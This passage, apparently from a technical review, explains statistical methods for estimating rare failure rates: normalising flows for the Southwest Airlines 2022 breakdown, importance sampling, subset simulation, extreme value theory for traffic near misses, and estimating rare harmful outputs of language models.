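| Fixed label instead of a tuned one | −0.96 | 46.2 | 7.86 | −2.02 |
| No normal data | −1.12 | 46.1 | −9.22 | −2.03 |
| No random subsets | −1.03 | 43.9 | −3.65 | −2.05 |

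According to Dawson and colleagues, the random subsets contribute most of the improvement, and for the drone the normal data matter just as much. The two low drone scores are very noisy, with standard deviations of 10 and 11, so some of those runs probably failed completely.

Tuning the label, the step the method is named after, adds very little. On the drone, the fixed label did better. In a separate test on the seismic problem, tuning helped for every number of subsets, but the gain in the table is only 0.1.

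The full method's scores also differ between the two tables. On the drone it scored 7.55 in the first and 6.95 in the second, a difference two-thirds as large as its lead over the ensemble. On flight delays, the difference of 0.10 is almost as large as its lead of 0.12.

The CalNF paper reduced the number of failures in its toy problem while keeping the 1,000 normal points. Performance was good with at least 100 failures, began to deteriorate between 50 and 20, and fell sharply below 20. A larger β helped when failures were very scarce and hurt when there were plenty, so CalNF does not entirely remove the problem of choosing a penalty.

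The benchmarks have between about 2 and 50 normal records per failure record, compared with 9,999 in the fleet example. The imbalance may not matter much for this method, since an engineer can leave out some of the normal records. The difficulty probably comes from the small number of failures, but the toy experiment changed both that number and the ratio of normal records to failures, so it can't separate their effects.

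### Detecting new failures

An engineer can also use CalNF as a failure detector by scoring each new record under the tuned label. A high score means the record fits the learned failure distribution.

On the seismic problem, CalNF had the highest AUC, 0.79, compared with 0.74 for a standard flow-based detector. On the drone problem, CalNF's AUC was 0.70, while the standard detector's was 0.65, or 0.74 with a hand-tuned KL penalty. The detector with the penalty also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.70 compared with 0.66 for CalNF, but CalNF's drone results varied less from run to run.

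On the drone, the ensemble had the second-best ELBO but an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. A model can therefore fit recorded failures well without distinguishing them from normal flights. The ensemble's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.36. Guessing gives an area equal to the share of failures in the test set, so about a third of the test cases were probably failures. Precision would be far lower in ordinary flying, where failures are much rarer.

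### The Southwest Airlines breakdown

A winter storm reached Denver on 21 December 2022, and over the next ten days Southwest Airlines' schedule collapsed across the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers.

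Cancellations rose from under 5% of flights to over 50% in the first four days. From 25 December, dispatchers deliberately cancelled up to 77% of flights in a day and moved crews between airports to reset the network. Dawson and colleagues studied only the first four days, before the reset, and fitted their model to public data on scheduled and actual flight times and cancellations at the ten busiest airports.

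The model has 140 hidden conditions. Forty of them are the average time an aircraft spends queuing and taxiing, the minimum turnaround time between flights, the number of aircraft at the start of the day and the baseline cancellation rate at each airport. The other 100 are average travel times between airports.

The simulator moves through the day in steps of 15 minutes. At each step, the chance that the airline cancels a departing flight is

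1 − (1 − baseline rate) × σ(10 × available aircraft / departures due), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

With a baseline rate of 2% and an aircraft for every departure, the chance of cancellation is 2%. With one aircraft for ten departures, it is 28%. Dawson and colleagues describe the chance as approaching 100% when aircraft run out, but the printed formula gives 51% when none are left. Flights that are not cancelled but have no aircraft wait for the next step.

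They found longer queuing and taxiing times at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but no significant increase at Las Vegas, which did not. This agrees with the official accounts, which mention the weather and a lack of de-icing equipment.

On the first day, the inferred number of aircraft at each airport was about normal. Over the next three days, a growing shortage appeared at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Midway. MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025) describes an aircraft that starts the day in California, flies to Denver and ends the day in Las Vegas. When the storm stops it in Denver, Las Vegas has one fewer aircraft the next morning.

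This is a plausible mechanism, but the analysis can't establish that it caused the collapse. Southwest's aircraft positions were not public, so Dawson and colleagues had to infer them, and they report no check against the airline's own records. In MIT's account, Dawson describes the results as what the reserves "could have been".

The model also leaves out crews, which other accounts treat as central to the crisis. Fortune (2022) reported that the vice president of the pilots' union blamed outdated scheduling software and called the storm only the catalyst. *RecovAir* (2025), a study of the same crisis, reports that the airline lost track of its crews and assigned them to flights they couldn't reach. The airline's separate scheduling programs for aircraft and crews produced plans that contradicted each other.

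Missing crews and missing aircraft look similar in flight data because both delay or cancel flights. CalNF's simulator has no crews, so it can only reproduce cancellations caused by missing crews through other factors, such as a higher baseline cancellation rate or a shortage of aircraft. A 28% baseline cancellation rate with plenty of aircraft produces as many cancellations as a 2% rate with one aircraft for ten departures. The pattern of delays can help distinguish these two cases, but not if missing crews also cause delays.

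Even if Las Vegas really was short of aircraft, the shortage could have been a symptom of the crew problem. If flights couldn't leave Denver because their crews were missing, their aircraft wouldn't have reached Las Vegas either.

Dawson and colleagues suggest that aircraft reserves at Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas might give early warning of future disruptions. Testing this would require data on how often those reserves run low and then recover without a crisis, since an alarm that also goes off in many ordinary weeks would be of little use.

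### Follow-up work and limits

Most of the published follow-up so far concerns the airline crisis. *Probing and Modeling Large-Scale Airline Network Disruptions*, an earlier companion study by Peng, Kamat and colleagues, examined the same crisis with probabilistic programming and with agent-based modelling, which simulates each participant separately. It shares several authors with the CalNF paper.

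*RecovAir* is an agent-based simulator that includes crews, although their schedules are synthetic because the real ones are proprietary. In its simulation of 22 December, a simple rule for reassigning aircraft and crews did nearly as well as Southwest did, even though the rule used no special flights to reposition crews. A simulator of this kind could replace the one without crews, though *RecovAir* doesn't test CalNF's conclusions. According to MIT, Dawson is now applying the methods to failures in power networks. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of CalNF.

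CalNF takes longer to train than the simpler methods. On the flight-delay benchmark, it took 174 minutes, compared with 148 for the ensemble and 84 for the KL penalty. Once trained, it runs as fast as an ordinary flow.

A more serious limit is that CalNF works only if failures share some structure with normal operation. Equations of the same form, with different parameter values, still describe a drone with a jammed elevator, so normal flights provide useful information about it. If a wing broke off, those equations would no longer apply, and the normal flights could mislead the model.

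Dawson and colleagues used neural spline flows in CalNF. These flows have light tails when the noise is Gaussian (see the previous section), so CalNF is poorly suited to predicting failures much more extreme than the recorded ones.

CalNF also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, which Dawson and colleagues leave to future work. The failure records alone are not enough to estimate this. If an airline has had one such crisis in ten years, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one crisis in 400 years to one in two years. Narrowing that range takes either many more years of operation or a simulator that can generate new failures.

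## Estimating a failure rate by sampling towards the failures

A simulator can generate the failures that real records lack. An engineer draws conditions such as gusts and gaps from the distribution expected in service, runs the system under each, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the relative standard error of this estimate for a failure rate P and N runs:

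relative error = √((1 − P) / (N × P))

If P is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs, which contain about 100 failures. At one minute per run, that is about 190 years of computer time. A million runs would have a 37% chance of containing no failures, which would make the estimate zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, as the first section explained, draws conditions from a distribution that favours failures (called the proposal, q) and uses weights to undo the bias:

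estimate = (1/N) × sum over the runs that failed of p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the density of condition x in service. If the proposal produces some condition 1,000 times as often as service does, a failure under that condition counts for 1/1,000. The two factors cancel, so the average of the estimate is

sum over failing x of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = sum over failing x of p(x) = P

(For continuous conditions, the sums are integrals.) The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that gives every failing condition some chance of appearing.

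Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds 4, measured in standard deviations from the average, and gusts follow the bell curve. The true failure rate is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal is a bell curve centred on 4 instead of 0, so a gust of x has weight e^(8 − 4x). Eight draws might give gusts of 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.9 and 5.3. The last four cause crashes, with weights of 0.000151, 0.000068, 0.000009 and 0.000002. Dividing the sum of these weights by eight gives an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 9% below the true rate.

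That is partly luck, since the standard error with eight draws is about 75%. But 450 draws reduce it to 10%, while plain simulation needs 3.2 million draws to do the same.

The best proposal is the distribution of the failures. Every draw would then fail and have a weight of exactly P, so one run would give the answer. Building this proposal exactly requires already knowing P, but a good approximation is nearly as useful. Normalising flows are well suited to approximating it because they can represent complicated shapes and still give the exact density q(x) that the weight requires.

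### Nested levels

A flow can't learn the distribution of failures from runs that never fail. The usual solution is to reach mild failures first and then worse ones, as in subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001. This requires the simulator to return a margin, a number measuring how close each run came to failing. For the drone, the margin is 4 minus the gust.

One gust in ten exceeds 1.28, one in 100 exceeds 2.33, one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09 and one in 10,000 exceeds 3.72. Of the gusts above 3.72, about 31.7% also exceed 4. The failure rate is the product of the steps:

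0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵

The computer estimates one factor at a time. It starts with ordinary gusts and keeps those above 1.28. It makes small random changes to these to produce a new batch, rejecting any change that drops a gust below 1.28. About a tenth of the new batch exceeds 2.33, and the process repeats from there.

Estimating a 10% chance from N independent runs gives a relative error of 3/√N. A failure rate of one in a million takes six such steps, and their errors combine to about 7.3/√N. A total error of 10% therefore takes about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for direct sampling. Real cases need more, because runs that descend from the same starting point resemble one another. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of steps, so a failure rate of one in a trillion, which takes twelve steps, would need four times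 as many.

### Learning a proposal level by level

*Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas in a method called NOFIS. The flow starts from the ordinary distribution of conditions and grows in stages, one for each level. The first stage learns to concentrate its samples past the first level. Training then freezes those layers and adds new ones for the second level. Each stage starts with samples close to its target, so enough of them pass the next level for training to work. The distribution learned in the last stage is the proposal.

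The target for a stage with level a is

density proportional to p(x) where the margin is at most a

density proportional to p(x) × e^(−τ(margin − a)) elsewhere

The constant τ sets how quickly the density falls outside the level. A sharp cut-off to zero would break training, because a single sample outside the level would make the loss infinite. If every sample were inside, the loss would only pull the flow back towards the ordinary distribution. Training also requires the rate at which the margin changes with each condition, which many simulators don't provide.

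The ten tests, each with 2 to 62 varying inputs, included five mathematical functions, several circuit and device models, and an image classifier. Their failure rates ranged from about 2 in a billion to 5 in 10,000. NOFIS used between 7,000 and 197,500 runs per test, and its average error in the logarithm of the rate was between 0.07 and 0.61. If these are natural logarithms, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 to 1.84.

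In one test, the system fails when a point drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve lands in either of two small circles far from the centre. The failure rate is 4.74 × 10⁻⁶. Training took 32,000 runs, and the final estimate took 20 more and had an error of 0.11. Plain simulation would need about 21 million runs to get within 10%.

Subset simulation, which uses no flow, was often nearly as good as NOFIS. On an amplifier circuit its error was 0.08, against 0.07 for NOFIS with the same 45,000 runs, and on the image classifier it did slightly better than NOFIS. The flow's clearest advantage was on a function with 40 inputs, where the error was 5.80 for subset simulation and 0.38 for NOFIS. Much of the gain over plain simulation therefore seems to come from the levels, and the flow helps most where subset simulation performs poorly.

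Gao and colleagues found little benefit over plain simulation for failure rates above about one in 10,000. They also set the levels by hand, aiming for each to be about ten times rarer than the one before. An engineer who doesn't yet know how rare each level is has to find the levels by trial and error, which takes more simulation runs.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, choose the steps automatically. They replace the levels with a ladder of distributions:

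density on rung k proportional to p(x) × e^(−βₖ × max(margin, 0))

On the first rung, β is 0, which gives ordinary conditions. As β rises, safe conditions become less likely. After each rung, the algorithm uses the current runs to choose the next β, then moves its samples in directions that reduce the margin without making the conditions too improbable.

The failure rate is estimated by multiplying the ratios between the total areas under neighbouring curves, then correcting for samples on the last rung that still don't fail. Each ratio is estimated from samples on both rungs, and the estimate is inaccurate if the two distributions barely overlap. A flow on each rung therefore maps the samples to something close to a standard bell curve, so that neighbouring rungs overlap almost completely. The formula accounts for how the flows stretch the distributions, so the ratios stay the same.

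The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. Every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator queries depending on the problem. "Multilevel splitting" is a nested-levels method.

| System | Failure rate | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
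| Toy car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Always estimating zero would give an error of 100%, so plain simulation was useless for the mathematical function and the first rocket. For the racing programs, the figures measure only the spread between trials. The reference rates for these programs came from two million plain runs, which would contain only about 19 failures of program B.

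The racing programs show why the failure rate is worth estimating. Their average scores were almost identical, 903 and 899, but program A scored disastrously low about 2.6 times as often as program B. The racing simulator doesn't report how the score changes with the shape of the track, so Sinha and colleagues estimated this with a fitted approximation that takes little compute.

### Searching in a flow's latent space

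Kruse and colleagues train the flow on ordinary runs, including the safe ones. The flow maps the distribution of simulated outcomes, which may have an awkward shape, to a standard bell curve in a latent space. They then search for failures in that space using standard importance sampling methods, with an ellipsoid around representative failures marking the failure region. The search needs no further simulator runs because the flow replaces the simulator.

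The table compares a search in the flow's space with the same search in the original space. Each error is an average over 100 trials, or 20 for the aircraft, and is given with the standard deviation between trials.

| System | Failure rate | Runs used to train the flow | Error in the flow's space | Error in the original space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | 100,000 | +48% ± 8% | −54% ± 27% |
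| Racing car in a corner | 0.62% | 500,000 | −4% ± 1% | −1% ± 66% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.43% | 1,000,000 | −61.5% ± 0.1% | −100.0% ± 0.0% |

The racing car is a clear success, since the search in the original space was right on average but useless in any single trial. For the robot, a second search method in the original space had an average error of 6%, lower than either entry in the table.

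These failures are common enough that their rate can be estimated without importance sampling. The million F-16 runs that trained the flow would contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them would give a relative error of about 1.5%. The method would be worth using for failures too rare to appear in the training runs. But the flow would then have to be accurate in a tail where it had little training data, a difficulty described in the section on normalising flows.

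### When the proposal misses a failure region

The F-16 results also show that a method can give consistent answers that are badly wrong. Suppose gusts from either side can crash the drone, so that it fails above 4 or below −4. The true rate is now 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who knows only about the failures above 4 centres the proposal there as before, and 450 runs give about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true rate, with a reported error of 10%. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

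The estimator is still unbiased because about one draw in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ would fall below −4, and its weight of at least 26 billion would make up for its rarity. In practice no such draw happens, so the failures on that side count as zero. This doesn't show up in the reported error, which is calculated from the spread of the weights in the draws that did happen.

The F-16 search in the original space estimated a failure rate of practically zero in all 20 trials. Kruse and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of real failures with a generated sample nearby. Coverage was 2% in the original space and 59% in the flow's space, so missed failures probably explain at least part of the error in both spaces. Kruse and colleagues don't discuss the cause of the error, and errors in the flow itself could have contributed.

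One safeguard is to draw some conditions from a much wider distribution. If a tenth of the drone's draws came from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, about 0.8% of all draws would be below −4. A thousand runs would then contain about eight crashes from the forgotten side. This works less well with dozens of conditions, because most draws from a wide distribution are then combinations that hardly ever occur.

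Another check uses known failures, from accident records or a separate search. A flow gives the exact density q at any point, so the engineer can calculate the weight p/q for each known failure. A crash at −4.2 has a weight of about 59 billion under the one-sided proposal, which clearly shows that the proposal has missed it. This check can't reveal a failure region that nobody has found.

### Mixtures that spread out

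Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, try to cover separate failure regions with a proposal that has several components. Each component starts as its own bell curve, and one shared flow transforms them all. The training objective favours a mixture that matches a softened version of the failure distribution. It also favours components that differ from the mixture as a whole, which pushes them apart. During training, some draws come from a wide Cauchy distribution. The method needs no information about how the margin changes with the conditions, so it works with simulators that return only the margin.

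Their most informative test is a function of two inputs that fails when the absolute value of their product is at least 10. The failures form four separate regions, one in each quadrant, with a total failure rate of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵.

| Runs in total | Error with two components | Error with four components |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | 51% | 3.3% |
| 72,000 | 49% | 2.1% |
| 352,000 | 42% | 1.5% |
| 702,000 | 38% | 1.4% |

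A proposal that covers two of four equal regions would be expected to have an error of about 50%. Using nearly 20 times as many runs reduced the error only to 38%, while adding two more components almost eliminated it without any extra runs.

Helal and Elvira say that the engineer doesn't need to know the number of failure regions in advance, but this table suggests that the choice of components matters a lot. Adding components requires no more simulator runs, so it seems sensible to use more than the engineer expects to need. However, extra components can increase the error. On a ring-shaped failure region with the smallest training batches, the error was 6.8% with four components and 4.4% with two.

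On the two-circle function that NOFIS also used, a mixture of two components gave an error of 1.4% with 72,000 runs. In harder tests with 100 to 300 inputs and failure rates of around 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, the average error in the logarithm was 0.06 to 0.12, against about 0.2 for subset simulation. All the test systems were mathematical functions, not simulators of real machines. No comparison was run without the repulsion, so its contribution is unknown. The final estimate uses samples only from the learned mixture, not the wide distribution, so nothing protects it against a region that training missed.

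### Improbable outputs of language models

A language model answers so many requests that even a very improbable output will occur. If a model handles a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% on any day and 99.9% over a week. At a billion requests a day, the model would give about 1,000 harmful answers a day.

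Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied randomness in the input. In a task similar to the one Parulekar and Liu used for their score, they estimated how often a small model ranks one particular token highest, with true probabilities in the same range. They drew the random texts from eight formally defined distributions. Each method had about 65,000 model calls, while the reference values took 4.3 billion.

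Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first samples a token more often at a given input position if it tends to raise the target's score there. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Two others extrapolate from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The better of these splits each internal state into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and recombines them in every possible pair, which turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

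The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss from the section on checking probabilities (lower is better).

| Method | One-layer model | Two-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Split and recombine | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
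| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high, so even the best method was imprecise. The raw estimates would look worse, because many were exactly zero, which makes this loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's output before computing the loss, using a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone studying a new model would not have such tokens without doing the brute-force sampling.

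Importance sampling also needs new runs for every target, so 256 target tokens take about 17 million model calls, whereas splitting and recombining reuses the same 65,000 calls for all of them. Importance sampling can also count only the failures it finds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash almost immediately.

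*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's answers to a fixed request vary. It proposes sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. These weights can vary enormously for long answers. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction on each of 500 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 145. To limit this, the copy can write only the beginning of an answer and leave the rest to the original model, whose tokens don't change the weight.

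Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates used 1,000 answers per request and mostly agreed with reference estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

The reference is weak at that level. If the true probability is one in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary answers contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Agreement with it therefore can't show that the estimate for a single request is within a factor of two of the true probability. The results also depend on another model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, its mistakes alone would produce an estimate of about one in 10,000.

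Weighted ensemble sampling does not need an altered copy. It generates many partial answers in parallel, each with a weight, and scores how close each is to the harmful outcome. It duplicates the closest ones, dividing their weight among the copies, and merges some of the others, adding their weights together. For example, a partial answer with a weight of 0.01 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each, which then continue differently. The total weight stays the same, so the final weight of the harmful answers is an unbiased estimate of their probability. The method is essentially nested levels applied to a process that unfolds over time, and it needs a score that rises well before the harmful outcome.

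### The simulator and the assumed conditions

Even a perfect estimate describes only the simulated system under the assumed conditions. When failures are rare, small errors in those assumptions can change the failure rate several-fold. If the drone's gusts are really 10% more variable than the engineer assumed, the one-sided failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times as high. Reducing the sampling error from 10% to 1% matters little by comparison.

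The toy car in the neural bridge sampling tests shows the same problem. Other researchers had proved that its controller would succeed from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave it a tiny random starting speed, it failed 16 times in a million. They warn that a gap between assumed and real conditions could make people overconfident in a system.

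Importance sampling does let the engineer test some of these assumptions with little extra computation. The runs don't depend on p, which affects only the weights, so the engineer can replace p with a distribution of stronger gusts and recalculate the failure rate from the same runs. This works as long as the proposal still covers the conditions that contribute to the new rate. But reweighting can't correct the simulator's physics or add a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out, such as the missing crews in the airline model.

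## Extrapolating from near failures to failures not yet seen

Importance sampling needs a simulator that can produce the failure. Without one, an engineer can still measure how close ordinary operation comes to failing, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to the point of failure. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

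### Two families of curves

Suppose an engineer splits a long record into blocks, such as days, and keeps the largest value from each. The theory assumes that the values are independent and come from one distribution. If the block maxima, after shifting and rescaling, settle into a stable shape as the blocks grow, that shape must belong to the generalised extreme value (GEV) family:

chance that a block's maximum is at most x = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

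The location μ sets where the curve lies, the scale σ sets its width, and the shape parameter ξ sets how its tail behaves. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and 1/ξ is the tail index that flows with adjustable tails also need. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), and the tail falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at μ − σ/ξ, and values beyond that point have zero probability.

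Keeping one value per block wastes data, because the second-worst moment of a bad day may be worse than anything on a quiet one. The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

chance that a value above u exceeds it by more than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

For ξ = 0 this is e^(−y/σ). The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV formula, but σ is a different scale that depends on the threshold.

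### From passing gaps to the chance of contact

In an invented example, a camera at a junction records the smallest gap between two vehicles in each of 10,000 encounters. No vehicles touch, but 200 encounters have a gap under 1 metre. An engineer defines the excess as y = 1 metre − gap, so smaller gaps give larger excesses. Contact means an excess of 1 metre or more.

Suppose the average excess is 0.2 metres. If ξ is 0, σ is also 0.2, and the chance that a close encounter ends in contact is e^(−1/0.2), or 0.67%. Since 2% of encounters are close, the estimate is about 135 contacts per million encounters. Without the curve, we could conclude from 10,000 encounters with no contact only that the rate is probably below 300 per million.

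Other shapes fit the same average excess if σ = 0.2 × (1 − ξ).

| Shape ξ | Chance that a close encounter ends in contact | Contacts per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.013% | 2.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.23% | 47 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 135 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 241 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 347 |

At ξ = −0.3, the tail stops at an excess of 0.87 metres, so the fitted probability of contact is zero. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n close encounters. With 200 close encounters and an estimate of 0, the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.14 to 0.14, which corresponds to between 22 and 284 contacts per million. With 20 close encounters, the interval would run from no contacts to over 500 per million.

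### Time to collision and other surrogate measures

Distance alone is a poor measure of danger on the road, since a 5-metre gap is ordinary in a queue and alarming at 70 mph. Traffic engineers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which combine distance with movement. The best known is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed its movement:

TTC = gap / closing speed

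A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. If the gap isn't shrinking, the TTC is infinite. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash is (closing speed)² / (2 × gap), here 2.5 metres per second squared. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and found no measure that suits every situation. Simple time to collision (TTC) suits vehicles following one another, and a two-dimensional version extends it to crossing paths. Post-encroachment time suits crossings and pedestrians, but it can't trigger a warning because it can be calculated only after the encounter ends.

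The same value can also indicate different levels of danger in different places. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that a TTC of 3 seconds may be dangerous on a motorway but not for a driver slowing towards an urban junction.

### Crash risk from self-driving cars' sensors

Self-driving cars record the movements of everything around them, including near misses between other vehicles. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used Waymo recordings from six busy urban sites, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and gives every vehicle's position ten times a second.

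For each pair of vehicles, they projected both paths forward, holding acceleration and steering constant and treating the vehicles as circles. A pair counted as a near miss if the circles would touch within 3 seconds. Each pair formed one block, represented by its lowest TTC. This gave 422 near misses, with 45 to 108 per site.

They fitted GEV curves to the negative of the TTC, so that a crash is a value of 0 or more and its chance is

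chance of a crash = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

In the best version, μ and σ depend on the vehicles' speeds and accelerations, and each site has its own parameters, which the model estimates jointly with those of the other site in the same city.

Anis and colleagues couldn't compare the predictions with recorded crashes, because Waymo had removed the places and dates from the data. They compared estimated and observed numbers of severe near misses instead. These are the totals over the six sites:

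| TTC below | Estimated near misses | Observed near misses | Observed / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 83.3 | 76 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 seconds | 22.4 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 seconds | 8.8 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 seconds | 4.8 | 2 | 0.42 |

The last column works like the occurrence ratio used to check tail calibration. It falls as the near misses become more severe, so the model overstates the risk most where data are scarcest. With so few events, any one gap between prediction and observation could be due to chance.

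The same pattern appeared in a larger study, though. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (crash occurrence risk), modelled 10 junctions and 18 one-way stretches between them along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They used 11-second recordings from self-driving cars in Argoverse 2, a public dataset. They represented vehicles as rectangles instead of circles and added near misses with kerbs and central reservations. Nearly all 28 locations had at least 30 near misses, a common minimum for fitting GEV curves.

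The model was trained on 70% of the near misses and tested on whether it could pick out the severe ones among the rest. For near misses between vehicles, the AUC was 0.89 between junctions and 0.82 at junctions. For near misses with kerbs and central reservations, it was 0.79 and 0.75. The model again predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones.

Crash records exist for this road, but their locations are too imprecise to match to the near misses. As a result, neither study shows whether its predicted crash risks are correct. The AUC doesn't show this either, because it measures only how well the predictions rank cases by risk.

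### Learning risk from ordinary driving

Jiao and colleagues avoid both crash records and a fixed TTC threshold by measuring how unusual a gap is for its circumstances. Their model learns, from ordinary driving, the distribution of gaps that drivers keep at given speeds. It assumes that this distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. If F(s) is the share of gaps smaller than s in those circumstances, then

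conflict probability = (1 − F(s))^n

This is the chance that n ordinary encounters would all have gaps of at least s. The intensity n sets how rare a conflict has to be. A warning system can fix n and monitor the probability. Someone assessing a road can instead find the largest n for which the probability is at least 50%.

Suppose the median gap in some situation is 20 metres, and the logarithm of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 3.3% of gaps are then below 8 metres, so an 8-metre gap has an intensity of about 20. A 5-metre gap has an intensity of about 250. Jiao and colleagues note that intensity is not the chance of a crash, and they identify collisions with the case where n approaches infinity.

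They trained the model on lane changes filmed by drones on German motorways. They tested it on real near-crashes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded American drivers in the early 2000s and whose event database lists 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. Because some sensor data were missing or inaccurate, they could reconstruct the vehicles' paths in only 180 events. Of these, 66 near-crashes and four crashes met their conditions for the test, but they excluded the crashes because the crash data were less reliable.

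The model gave warnings at least as effective as those from TTC and two braking-based measures. This is good evidence that the method transfers, since the country, decade and manoeuvres all differed from those in the training data. The model was trained on lane changes, but in 47 of the 66 near-crashes the danger came from the vehicle in front. However, every test recording contained a near-crash, so the safe driving in the test was from the seconds before one. The false-alarm rate could be quite different over thousands of hours of uneventful driving.

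### Forecasting the worst case for a language model

A company that tests a language model on 1,000 requests and then serves millions has a similar problem. Even if no test answer is harmful, some requests may come closer than others to producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this by the elicitation probability p, the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour if someone sends it many times. They convert p into a score:

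score = −ln(−ln p)

If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it. The score that one request in n exceeds, Q, satisfies

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

where a and b are the fitted slope and intercept.

The simplest extrapolation uses a line through two points. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the highest p is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. Then −ln p is 9.2 for the top 0.1% of requests and 13.8 for the top 1%. Along the line, −ln p shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in rarity, which gives 6.1 for the top 0.01% and 4.1 for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore have a p of about 1.7%, although the highest in the test was 0.01%. If the highest p in the test had been 1 in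 100,000, the forecast would be about 0.03%, or 50 times lower. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity to a single request but doesn't remove it.

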